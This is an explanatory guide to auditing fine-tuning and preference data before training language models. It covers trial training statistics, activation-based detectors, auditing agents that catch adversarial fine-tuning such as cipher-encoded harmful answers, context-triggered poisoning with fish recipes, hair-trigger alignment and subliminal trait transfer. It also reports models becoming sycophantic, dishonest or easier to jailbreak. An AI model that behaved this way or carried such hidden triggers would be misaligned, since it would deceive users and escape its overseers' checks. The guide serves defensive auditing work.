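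Each feature that passes is a hypothesis about what the model will learn. If flattery is consistently stronger in the preferred answers, preference tuning will probably make the model flatter people more, even if nobody meant to reward it. The developer can review the list before training and decide which of these behaviors the model should learn.

Bhalla and colleagues applied this method to Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset. They found that a model trained on it is easier to jailbreak and more sycophantic than the same model before preference tuning. Xiao and Aranguri found a similar weakening of refusals in OLMo 2, but they started from a fault in a finished model rather than from the data.

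The model may not learn every feature on the list. In a dataset with hundreds of thousands of pairs, a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so a developer also needs to check how large the difference is. Two features that usually occur together will both pass the test, which cannot show which one the model will learn. The method also needs rejected answers for comparison, which ordinary fine-tuning data does not have.

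### Four ways to block an unwanted lesson

Once a developer knows which concept to worry about, deleting rows is only one of the options. Bhalla and colleagues compare four remedies by starting from a standard result about training with rewards. If training raises the average reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, the ideal final model satisfies

> new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

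where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward in preference tuning can be treated as a sum of separate concept scores. For example, suppose that β is 0.1 and that flattery adds 0.2 to an answer's reward. Flattering answers then become exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable relative to equally good answers without flattery. Each remedy tries to remove that extra term and leave the others in place.

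| Remedy | What the developer does | Why the model should learn less flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes examples, passages or tokens where flattery explains the preference | Flattery no longer predicts which answer is better |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction to flatter during training and removes it afterwards | The instruction already accounts for the flattery |
| Steering | Adds a flattery direction to the model's activations during training | The shifted activations already produce the flattery |
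| Reward shaping | Subtracts a flattery score from the reward | Flattery no longer earns anything extra |

The concepts separate neatly only if they are independent. If flattering answers also tend to be warmer, subtracting flattery may remove some of the warmth.

To compare the remedies, Bhalla and colleagues first trained five traits into Llama 3.1, including cheerfulness, formality, conflict avoidance and overconfidence. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts, and the preferred answers to 5% of the preference prompts, to show the trait. This was enough to teach every trait. They then repeated the preference tuning with each remedy.

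All four remedies substantially reduced the traits, though the amount varied by trait. Filtering individual tokens was less reliable than the other three for broad traits such as conflict avoidance, presumably because conflict avoidance runs through a whole answer and few tokens are specific to it. The researchers knew which traits they had planted and built a direction for each from separate examples, so the results are good evidence about the remedies but don't test whether a developer could have found the traits in the first place.

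Inoculation prompting is the easiest to try because it changes only the text of the prompts. It works much like the educational version of the insecure code data. Dubiński and colleagues could still get misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 trained on that data by adding text similar to the training prompts. An inoculated model may likewise keep the trait and show it when a user happens to write something close to the removed instruction, so a developer should test the model with such prompts as well as ordinary ones.

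## Trial training and checking the trained model

Trial training means training a copy of the model on the data and testing how the copy behaves. It is the most direct way to measure a harmful effect, because it compares training with and without the data, as the definition does. It is practical for a small fine-tuning dataset, but a trial of pretraining data takes far more compute. Wang and colleagues needed at most about two hours on one processor to fine-tune a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, so five runs with the data and five without would take less than a day.

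### A fair comparison

Almost any fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the developer needs to compare the trained copy with a control as well as with the original model. The control is a second copy trained in the same way on matched data without the suspected fault. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code written for the same requests. They counted only the difference between the two results as emergent misalignment. Training on secure code also made models somewhat worse, and anyone comparing only with the original model would have wrongly blamed the security flaws for that part of the decline.

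A developer with no clean version of the data can have the model answer the same prompts and train the control on those answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tried this with a small Llama model. Training on the model's own answers to Alpaca and Dolly questions did much less damage than training on the datasets' original answers, so most of the damage came from the original answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

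If the dataset will be part of a larger mix, the trial should compare that mix with and without it. Training on the suspect data alone is simpler, but it doesn't reliably show the worst case. Clarke and colleagues found that the old bird names had little effect until current ones were added. Dubiński and colleagues also found that misalignment on some questions peaked when insecure code was only part of the mix.

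The trial should use the intended recipe too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding task. Significant misalignment appeared only later, so a trial stopped then would have approved the data. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the coding skill. This is a useful remedy, but it also means a good result at one learning rate may not hold at another.

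### How many responses to collect

Suppose the control misbehaves in 2% of its responses and the developer wants to notice if the new data raises this to 6%. A common approximation for the number of responses needed from each model is

> responses per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the rates are really equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 6% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.076 / 0.0016, or about 370. Detecting smaller differences takes many more responses.

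| Rate in control | Rate after training on the data | Responses needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 130 |
| 2% | 6% | 370 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |

The formula assumes that the responses are independent. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated answers to one question as independent understates the error. Suppose a developer asks eight questions 47 times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.1. The 376 answers then estimate one model's rate only about as precisely as 67 independent answers would. Asking both models the same questions recovers some of the lost precision, but using more questions is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version of the formula that accounts for the number of questions and the number of answers per question separately.

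Finding no significant difference does not show that the data is safe. Even if none of 370 independent responses is bad, the true rate of bad responses could be as high as 0.8%. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) recommends choosing the largest acceptable difference in advance, then checking that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. For a safety test, only the upper end of the interval matters. If the rate of bad responses is 2% and the data has no effect on it, a test needs about 2,400 responses per model to have an 80% chance of showing that the data adds less than one percentage point.

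### Why more responses do not replace more runs

A number called the seed controls the random choices in training, such as the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce two different models. With R runs and m independent responses from each, the average rate p has

> variance = (variance between runs) / R + p(1 − p) / (R × m)

Collecting more responses from each run reduces the sampling error within runs but not the variation between them. Suppose the true average is 6% and the runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 points. One run with 370 responses gives a standard error of 3.2 points, and 10,000 responses lower it only to 3.0. Splitting the original 370 responses across five runs of 74 lowers it to 1.8.

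Differences this large do occur. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the same small Llama model, trained on the same data with the same settings, complied with 73% or 82% of harmful requests depending on the seed. Dubiński and colleagues tried to suppress the Hitler persona with inoculation prompting. When they told the trained models to be funny in role-play, those from some seeds never gave their name as Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

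A statistically significant result from one training run can disappear when the training is repeated. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), adding training examples seemed to reduce errors with one random seed, but the improvement disappeared across three new seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a 7.7-point range across three runs of the same recipe on a 35-billion-parameter model, which was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change it tested. It estimated that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version.

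Other settings are much more stable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning procedure five times on resampled data and got very similar behaviour each time. A developer should measure the variation with a few pilot runs, though so few runs give an imprecise estimate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used three runs and could estimate only that the standard deviation was probably between 2.3 and 27.7 points.

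Averaging the runs and giving an interval is better than testing whether each run is significant. Schreiber and Goldstein called a model's misalignment consistent only if it was significant with both of their seeds, which was true of two of the 12 models. Three more had a significant result with one seed. But one of those three, Llama 3.1 70B, shifted by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale in its weaker run, nearly the same as the 1.02-point shift in a model they counted as consistent.

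### What to test for

The developer should choose the behaviours and questions before seeing any results, because someone who looks through enough results afterwards can easily find something alarming. Even with a fixed list, testing 20 independent behaviours at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so the analysis has to correct for the number of tests.

A fixed list can also miss a problem that nobody expected, such as the dishonesty that Anthropic traced to Claude Opus 4.7's business training. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) developed an open-ended search in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They group prompts by subject and collect answers from the model before and after the change. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference between the two versions.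 Another model then scores new answers by how well they fit the description, without being shown which version produced them. The method keeps a description only if these scores separate the two versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

To check the method, Pope and colleagues gave a Gemini model 36 different personas, one at a time, and searched for each using prompts on other subjects. In every run, at least one description matched the hidden persona. But they created the personas with an instruction in the prompt, which probably made them more obvious than a side effect of training. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two search methods on fine-tuned models. Both found emergent misalignment in a Qwen model, but neither detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. *Diff Mining* (2026)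 compares the probabilities of possible next tokens, which can shift before the written answers visibly change.

An open-ended search produces hypotheses, so the developer should test anything it finds on newly trained copies.

### Trying a smaller model first

When trials on the intended model cost too much, a developer can use a smaller substitute. Most of the side effects that Ye and colleagues found in a small model also appeared in other models, so a bad result from a substitute is a good reason for concern. A good result is less informative, because their search started with effects that a small model already showed and would have missed any that appear only in large models.

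Some effects grow with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models with over 200 billion parameters, and across their models the effect correlated with size at 0.67. That threshold doesn't apply to all training data, since bad career advice also misaligned the much smaller OLMo 3 7B. But a developer who tested the insecure code only on small models could easily have approved it. Training models of two or three sizes would show whether the effect grows, and the developer could then save the expensive runs for the data that needs them.

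### CANARY

A developer can also look for changes inside the trained model. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs 10 to 30 prompts on the subject of the training data through the model before and after fine-tuning and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It uses a sparse autoencoder to discard features of the difference that seem to reflect writing style, then sums the squares of what remains. It compares the resulting scores with those from a clean fine-tune of the same model. The method needs no generated text or labelled harmful examples.

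Parekh reports an AUROC of 1.000 when only 1% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, so the scores from the contaminated and clean models were almost perfectly separated. The test was narrow, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters that was trained on harmful medical advice and scored on medical prompts. Parekh also tested three other models, none larger than 2 billion parameters, at higher levels of contamination, and SmolLM2 reached only about 0.82.

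Scores also fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh trained the Qwen model with a small LoRA adapter. Parekh argues that a small adapter also limits the harm an attacker can plant. That may not be true of every trait, because Feng and colleagues passed on a preference for cats most strongly with the smallest possible adapter.

The AUROC compares scores for individual prompts, so it does not show how many clean models a developer would wrongly reject. Parekh puts that rate below 2.5%, but the figure follows from how the alarm threshold is defined, not from counting false alarms across many clean models.

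The gap between contaminated and clean scores grew only from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination to 3.67 at 20%. Twenty times as much harmful data should have produced a much larger gap, and Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share assumes that the score rises in proportion to contamination. The method may partly be detecting some other difference between the contaminated runs and the clean reference. Scoring many clean models against each other, with different seeds and different harmless data, would help rule this out.

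Parekh says that tests of the model's answers, which used only 30 prompts, detected nothing until contamination reached 7.5%. A model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time would give none in 30 prompts more than half the time, so a larger test might have detected the problem at a lower level of contamination.

Faults that researchers plant may also be easier to find than accidental ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched how often the models showed each quirk, but tools that read activations found it much more easily in some models than in others. One tool, which uses a second model to describe activations in words, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly and 16.3% of the time in models that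 had learned it from another model's answers. Quirks that the researchers worked into a model's ordinary preference tuning, the most realistic method, were usually among the hardest to find. CANARY would need to pass a similar range of tests before a developer could rely on it.

### Auditing agents

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate fine-tuned GPT models. The agent could read the training data, question the models from before and after fine-tuning, run a test of harmful requests and write code. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. Eight of the models had been fine-tuned using known attacks, such as training on harmful answers written in a cipher, and five had been fine-tuned on harmless data. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits that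 detected an attack at two false-alarm rates.

| Tools available to the agent | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Reading the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data, questioning, and a test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Questioning the models was almost useless until the agent could also read the data. In the cipher attack, for example, the model gave harmful answers only to encoded requests, so the agent had to learn the cipher from the training examples before it could encode its own requests.

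The false-alarm rates are rough because there were only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools. A single false alarm is therefore 1%, and allowing none reduced detection with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. A more stable approach gave ten audit reports to another agent, which made the final decision. Using only the data and questions to the models, this approach detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms.

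Even a 1% rate can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were attacks, the agent with all tools would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag about 99 harmless jobs.

Some of the false alarms may not be mistakes from a developer's point of view. The researchers classified Alpaca as harmless because nobody designed it as an attack, but the agent sometimes noticed that such data weakens refusals. They also classified the educational insecure code as harmless, although Dubiński and colleagues later got misaligned answers from a model trained on it. An agent that looks for harmful effects needs a test set labelled by what the training did to the model, regardless of what the data's supplier intended.

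### Behaviour that appears only in some contexts

A model can pass even a large test if no prompt resembles the situation in which it misbehaves. Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous fish recipes. None of these models gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions.

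The researchers then gave the same questions a maritime setting. GPT-4o trained on the 20% mix gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. It gave none to the ordinary versions of both questions, about making a quick buck and being bored on a road trip. The model also did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness, so checking for a general loss of ability would not have revealed the problem.

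More samples of the standard questions would not have helped either. The developer needs questions that use subjects, formats and phrases from the training data. For the recipes, that means asking about fishing as well as finance. This is harder with a large dataset that covers thousands of subjects, because the developer may not know which ones go together with bad answers. Grouping the data by subject and writing a few test questions for each group would cover more of the data, but could still miss a cue in the format or wording.

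### After the next update

A model that behaves well today may respond badly to later training. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that black-box tests, which examine only a model's answers, cannot rule this out. Two models can give identical answers to every possible prompt and still change differently when trained on the same data.

Two models can give the same outputs but respond differently to the same training step. If a model's output is a × b × x, where x is the input and a and b are parameters, then the settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every x. But the gradient for each parameter depends on the value of the other, so a small training step changes a × b in proportion to a² + b². That sum is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second, so the same step changes the second model's output about 50 times as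 much. Large networks have many more settings that give the same outputs, and the proof uses this freedom to build a model that gives a chosen forbidden answer after a single step on any given data.

Bakman and colleagues also trained real language models to behave this way. Their altered Llama model responded safely to 95.4% of the harmful requests in one test. After one training step on 32 ordinary Alpaca examples, the rate fell to 8.5%. The unaltered model stayed at about 97% throughout. A step on Dolly examples lowered the altered model's rate to 22.3%, while a step on school mathematics lowered it only to 92.3%. In a summary, Bakman and colleagues report that the failure persists over hundreds of steps.

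The researchers had to train for this result deliberately, and they do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. The theorem shows a limit on what testing a model's answers can guarantee, but not how often the problem occurs. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune a model can check more directly by applying a few typical updates to the trained copy and testing it again. The mathematics result shows why testing only one kind of update is not enough.

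### Harm that builds up over rounds

Repeated training on a model's own answers can turn a small change into a large one. Self-distillation trains a model to respond to a prompt as it would if the prompt included some extra text. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeated this many times, using each updated model to produce the next round of training answers. They started with 20 harmful requests that the original models all refused or answered safely, and the extra text was just the word "Excellent".

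Compliance on a separate set of harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters. The text "I like Owls" had a similar effect, but "Do not help with my request" did not, so repetition alone did not cause the increase. A simulated user who praised the model's refusals also raised Qwen3's compliance, to as much as 64%. These figures come from the point in training where the models scored worst, so they represent the worst case, not a typical run.

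Harmless requests could cause the damage too, but only when the researchers selected them using gradients rather than at random. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models and absent in the smallest, so a trial on the smallest one would again have missed the damage.

The researchers suggest that the extra text slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that each round builds on the last. At the start, a reviewer would have found only safe answers in the training data, and a test after the first few updates might have found little change in the model. A trial therefore has to run for as many rounds as the real process, with tests along the way that compare the current model with the original. If a developer compared each round only with the one before and accepted an increase of one percentage point each time, 20 rounds could add 20 points without failing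 the test.

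## Auditing a dataset supplied by someone else

A company that buys training data can use all of these methods, but it usually knows less about the data than a developer who collected it. It may not know who wrote the answers or what the supplier removed, so an audit has to start with the data's origin.

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune an open chat model with 8 billion parameters to answer customers' questions, and a seller offers it 52,000 instruction-response pairs. People wrote 22,000 of the responses, and a model the seller does not name wrote the other 30,000. The case is invented but realistic. The Alpaca dataset is the same size, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its developers distilled its instructions from GPT-3.5. The paper adds that synthetic data of this kind makes origins harder to trace.

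The company can establish the data's origin, screen the content, score the rows, predict the effect of the whole dataset, run a trial, decide, and record the result. The cheap steps come first, so the company can cancel the purchase after a bad result, before it pays for any training.

### What each kind of access allows

How much of this the company can do depends on its access to the model it will train.

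| Access | What the buyer can do | What the buyer still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Check origin, screen content, ask a language model to forecast side effects | Measure any effect on its own model |
| Open-weight learner | Also score rows by loss, gradient or representation, and simulate training | Confirm an effect without enough computing power for a trial |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Check the text, run trials, compare answers before and after training | Score rows with the learner itself, or control every part of the recipe |
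| Full control of training | All of the above, with the exact recipe and mix, repeated seeds and checks inside the trained model | Rule out behaviours that nobody tests for, or the effects of later training |

An API customer can score rows with an open model instead, though scores from the learner itself generally work better.

### Establishing origin

The company should first ask for documentation. A common format is the datasheet, which *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarises as covering a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, maintenance and distribution. For the model-written rows, the company also needs to know which model wrote them, which base model it came from, what instructions and extra training it had, and which responses the seller threw away.

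Many public datasets come without basic information such as a licence. Mahari and colleagues traced 1,858 datasets from 44 widely used collections and found that over 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licences they checked, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the dataset author's own licence, and often looked more permissive. They cut the share of unspecified licences to 30% by going back to the original sources, so an auditor can often recover missing information with some work.

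Documentation also tends to include little about risks. *SIEVE* (2025) cites an audit of 7,433 dataset repositories on Hugging Face, in which only 30.9% had any text in their dataset card, the page that describes the data. The repositories with text accounted for 95% of downloads, but even in the most popular ones, the section on biases, limitations and other considerations for use made up only about 2.1% of the card.

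Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, unsafe code in saved models and leaked passwords. These scans protect the computer that opens a file, but they do not test what a model would learn from the data.

Government guidance concentrates on tampering. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and American and foreign partners, recommends using a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and keeping a signed record of every change to a dataset. It also suggests that buyers require formal certification that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) similarly advises developers and users to "Know Your Supplier".

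These measures are worthwhile because tampering can be cheap. Some datasets are lists of web links, and the NSA guidance reports that an attacker could buy enough expired web addresses to poison one for as little as $60. But a hash shows only that a file matches the supplier's version. It does not detect changes made before publication, as New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and its partners note in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). A certificate covering known compromises would also miss side effects like Tulu 3's rejection of true claims about inventors, because nobody had compromised that data.

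The company should decline to buy the data at this stage if the seller has no right to sell it, or if the file does not match its hash and the seller cannot explain why. If the seller refuses to name the model, that is a bad sign, but the company can try to identify the model.

### Identifying the unnamed model

Language models have recognisable writing habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five commercial chat models and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each to tell the models apart. It identified the source of 97.1% of the remaining responses, compared with 20% for guessing. In a similar test with open models, accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the text. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of Qwen 2.5, compared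 with 25% for guessing.

These figures are for single responses. The company has 30,000, so even a classifier that is often wrong about one response could give a clear answer overall if one model wrote them all. But the classifier can choose only from the models in its training data. If the seller used a privately fine-tuned model, the classifier would probably pick a closely related model. It is also unlikely to detect that someone had told the model to love owls.

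Some sellers might show buyers a demonstration model trained on the data but keep the data private. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to use a trained model's answers to identify its teacher, the model that generated its training data. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues, but the trained models copied their teachers' patterns of parts of speech. This method needs a list of candidate teachers.

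The seller's unnamed model poses the most risk if it shares a base model with the company's own, because hidden traits then pass on much more strongly. A different base model lowers the risk without removing it. Tang and colleagues found small effects from subliminal learning between different base models, although *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as absent in that case. The review also suggests studying whether traits survive several rounds of distillation, which would matter if the seller's model had learned from another model's text.

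If the responses seem to come from a version of the company's own base model, and the seller will not explain what that version was trained to do, the company should refuse the 30,000 model-written rows. It could still consider the other 22,000.

### Screening the content

Suppose the unnamed model belongs to another family, so the audit continues. Tools that screen a whole dataset already exist. The one in *Safactory* (2026) checks post-training data for toxicity, bias, personal information, leaked secrets, factual errors, planted backdoors, sycophancy and several other risks, then combines the results into one weighted safety score. Good results on most risks could offset a disqualifying result on one, so the company should set a separate limit for each risk. The checks also don't involve the model the buyer will train, so every buyer would get the same score.

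Content screening can flag many harmless rows and still miss the dangerous ones. For one of their test attacks, Egler and colleagues took ordinary rows from HelpSteer, a public dataset, and hid among them rows that train a model to obey every request. The hidden rows made up 1% of the total. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.75% of the HelpSteer rows but none of the hidden ones. It helped to have a small language model read the data in chunks of 100 rows and pass anything suspicious to the auditing agent. The company would need 520 such chunks.

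Reading a sample is less reliable. Suppose the dataset contains 104 dangerous rows, or 0.2%. A random sample of 1,000 rows would miss all of them about 13% of the time. That estimate doesn't apply if the seller picks the sample, so the company should choose the rows itself.

A clean result is also weak evidence that a dataset has no hidden preferences. GPT-4o did not find them when Wang and colleagues had it look, even though they explained in the prompt that unintended behaviours can spread through subliminal learning.

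The company can usually delete a few abusive or dangerous rows and continue. It should stop if it finds illegal material. It should also stop if it finds text in a cipher that the seller cannot explain, because training on such text can teach a model to answer harmful requests in the same cipher.

### Scoring rows when few are harmful

The company can next use its model to score each row by how closely its gradient or representation matches those of reference examples. Even a good score produces mostly false alarms when harmful rows are rare. For example, if 1% of the 52,000 rows are harmful, and the score flags 90% of them and 5% of the harmless rows, about 85% of the flagged rows are harmless.

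| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rows | 468 | 52 | 520 |
| Harmless rows | 2,574 | 48,906 | 51,480 |
| All rows | 3,042 | 48,958 | 52,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged rows that are harmful, is 468 / 3,042, or about 15%, even though the score flags only one in 20 harmless rows.

The error rates in the example are also optimistic. A score with those rates would usually rank a harmful row above a harmless one in more than 92% of pairs. Reddy and colleagues' gradient score did worse than that at telling insecure code from secure code.

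It is tempting to use the number of flagged rows to estimate how many harmful rows the dataset contains. If h is the harmful share and f the flagged share, then

> f = 0.90h + 0.05(1 − h), so h = (f − 0.05) / 0.85

With 3,042 rows flagged, f is 5.85% and the estimate is 1%, which is correct. But if the true false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, harmless rows alone could account for every flag. So when harmful rows are rare, the estimate is useless unless the company knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. The estimate is more informative when f is large. If the score flagged a fifth of the dataset, the estimate would be about 18%, and the company should refuse the data unless all the harmful rows come from a part it can leave out.

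### Where to set the threshold

The company can reduce false alarms by flagging only rows with higher scores, but it will miss more harmful rows. For example, a higher threshold might find 60% of the harmful rows and flag 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rows flagged | 468 | 312 |
| Harmless rows flagged | 2,574 | 257 |
| Harmful rows missed | 52 | 208 |
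| Precision | 15% | 55% |

The higher threshold has much better precision, but it leaves four times as many harmful rows in the data. The lower threshold catches 156 more harmful rows and discards 2,317 more harmless ones, so it is the better choice if missing a harmful row is more than about 15 times as bad as losing a harmless one. That will often be true for a company with plenty of data. He et al. undid most of a model's refusals with 100 explicit harmful answers, although that training run contained no other data.

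This calculation assumes that every harmful row does the same damage and every harmless row has the same value. Discarding 5% of the harmless rows can do more damage than this calculation implies, because the flagged rows are not a random selection. Reddy and colleagues' filter removed an unusually large share of the examples from a source that teaches refusals. A filter could also remove the counterexamples that limit a habit, such as questions about real inventors. The company should compare the flagged rows with the rest by subject, format and source, and keep any group that the model needs.

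People could read the flagged rows and keep the harmless ones. At a minute each, 3,042 rows would take about 51 hours. That is feasible, but it works only if readers can recognise the harm, and a score that takes the model into account is most needed for rows that look ordinary.

Removing rows may also achieve nothing, as Rosser, Lee and colleagues found for most of the habits they tested. The company has to retrain the model to find out whether its filter works, and it should also train a version with the same number of rows removed at random for comparison.

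### Predicting the effect

Before paying for a trial, the company can predict how the dataset as a whole will change the model. It can have a language model report suspicious patterns in the data, or add the dataset's average activation to the original model and see how the answers change. It can also test its chosen method on the datasets with known side effects that Ye and colleagues released, which covered eight behaviours at first and 18 in a later version.

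No method yet reliably predicts which traits the unnamed model might pass on invisibly. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) distinguishes three standards that a check before training might meet. A predictive check gives scores that correlate with how much of a trait is passed on. A mechanistic check measures something the transfer depends on. A deployable check, which is the kind a buyer needs, has a fixed threshold with a known miss rate, even for an unknown trait in a different model.

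Madl's best check compares the direction of the student's first training step with the direction the teacher's parameters moved when it learned the trait. In small digit-recognition networks, the check almost perfectly distinguished cases where the trait transferred from cases where it didn't (AUROC 0.997). But the company would need the teacher's parameters, and a seller who won't name the model is unlikely to share them.

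The check was also unreliable for pretrained language models. In one experiment, Madl removed an organisation's name from everything the student was trained to predict. The student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about a 2,500-fold increase, because the teacher had also raised the probabilities of related words. Students also acquired a tendency to agree with users, at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and none of the four audits that Madl tried detected it. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than the plain text the company would buy, so the company's risk may be smaller.

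*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that when a steering vector was used to give a teacher a trait, the gradients of the teacher's data correlated with that vector. So a buyer could also, in principle, build vectors for a list of worrying traits and compare the dataset's gradients with each. This check would miss any trait not on the list, and nobody has yet shown how often it would raise false alarms on ordinary data.

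A buyer should rarely reject a dataset because of an unfavourable forecast alone, since most of the warnings from the best forecaster so far would probably be false. The buyer should instead use the forecast to choose which behaviours to test in the trial. But a buyer who cannot run a trial should treat a specific warning about a serious failure as a reason to refuse the dataset.

### What a seller can certify

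The seller can certify a dataset's effect only for models and recipes that it names, which limits how far the company can rely on the seller's tests. The effect depends on which model the company trains, what recipe it uses and what other data it adds, and the seller does not know these. In an honest certificate, the seller might state that, after five fine-tuning runs on a particular Llama model with an attached recipe, the rate of dishonest answers to 400 listed questions rose by less than one percentage point.

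Such a certificate would still be useful. Side effects often carry over from one model to another, so a bad result on any model named in the certificate is a strong warning. A good result is weaker evidence, because the same data can do very different amounts of damage to different models. For example, a certificate for Alpaca based on Llama 3 would have badly misled a buyer using Llama 3.1.

Sellers also have a reason to report only their best results, so a buyer should ask for every run and the full test prompts. To address doubts about whether code datasets are complete, clean and legally compliant, *SIEVE* proposes certificates that a computer can check. Similar certificates could record the results of trial training, but a buyer would still need to know that the seller had not left out the bad runs.

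The best test uses the buyer's own model and training recipe, but a seller may not want to hand over the data before being paid. An independent tester can receive both the data and the recipe, run the trial, and give the buyer only the results. Alternatively, a contract can let the buyer return the data if it fails the buyer's own trial.

### Running the trial

The company decides in advance to accept an increase of at most one percentage point in misaligned answers. It trains five versions of the model, five times each. The control uses only the company's existing data, and the other four add all or part of the seller's data. One of these adds only the 22,000 human-written rows. NCSC-NZ similarly recommends training models on different subsets of the data and investigating any that behave differently.

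The results below are invented. They assume 1,000 independent answers from each run and a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs.

| Data added to the company's own | Misaligned answers | Increase over control | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 2.0% | | |
| All 52,000 rows | 5.1% | 3.1 points | 4.1 points |
| All except the 3,042 flagged rows | 4.7% | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
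| All except 3,042 random rows | 4.8% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Only the 22,000 human-written rows | 2.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |

The full dataset clearly fails, and only the human-written rows pass. Removing the flagged rows hardly helps, and removing the same number at random helps about as much, so the company has no evidence that its score picks out the rows causing the failure.

A trial like this can be fairly cheap. In Egler and colleagues' study, fine-tuning jobs through OpenAI's API cost $120 each on average, and an audit in which an agent read the data and questioned the models cost about $1. At those prices, 25 training runs and an audit of each model would cost about $3,025. The company's own cost will depend on its model and the amount of data.

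The company can also look for words that have become unusually probable. Madl released a tool for this, distill-lint, which compares the trained model with the original. It doesn't need the teacher or any more training, and it can limit false alarms by also comparing against models trained on clean data. Madl warns that a clean result is not evidence against behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, so the company still needs test questions that resemble the training data.

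### Deciding and recording

In this example, the company should refuse the full dataset and offer to buy the human-written rows. The trial does not prove that the unnamed model's responses caused the problem, because the version without them also had 30,000 fewer rows. To find out, the company could train on 22,000 rows drawn at random from the full dataset. The company does not need the answer to make this purchase, but the seller might want it before replacing the other rows.

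If the company needed the whole dataset, it could try a remedy such as inoculation prompting and repeat the trial. It should then test the new version on fresh questions, because after several attempts one version could pass the original questions by luck.

The company should record enough for someone else to repeat the audit. The record needs:

- the file's hash, the seller's statements about its origin, and any rows removed
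- the exact model, training recipe, other data and system prompt
- the test questions, the judge, the limit chosen in advance and the result of every run
- the changes that would require a new audit.

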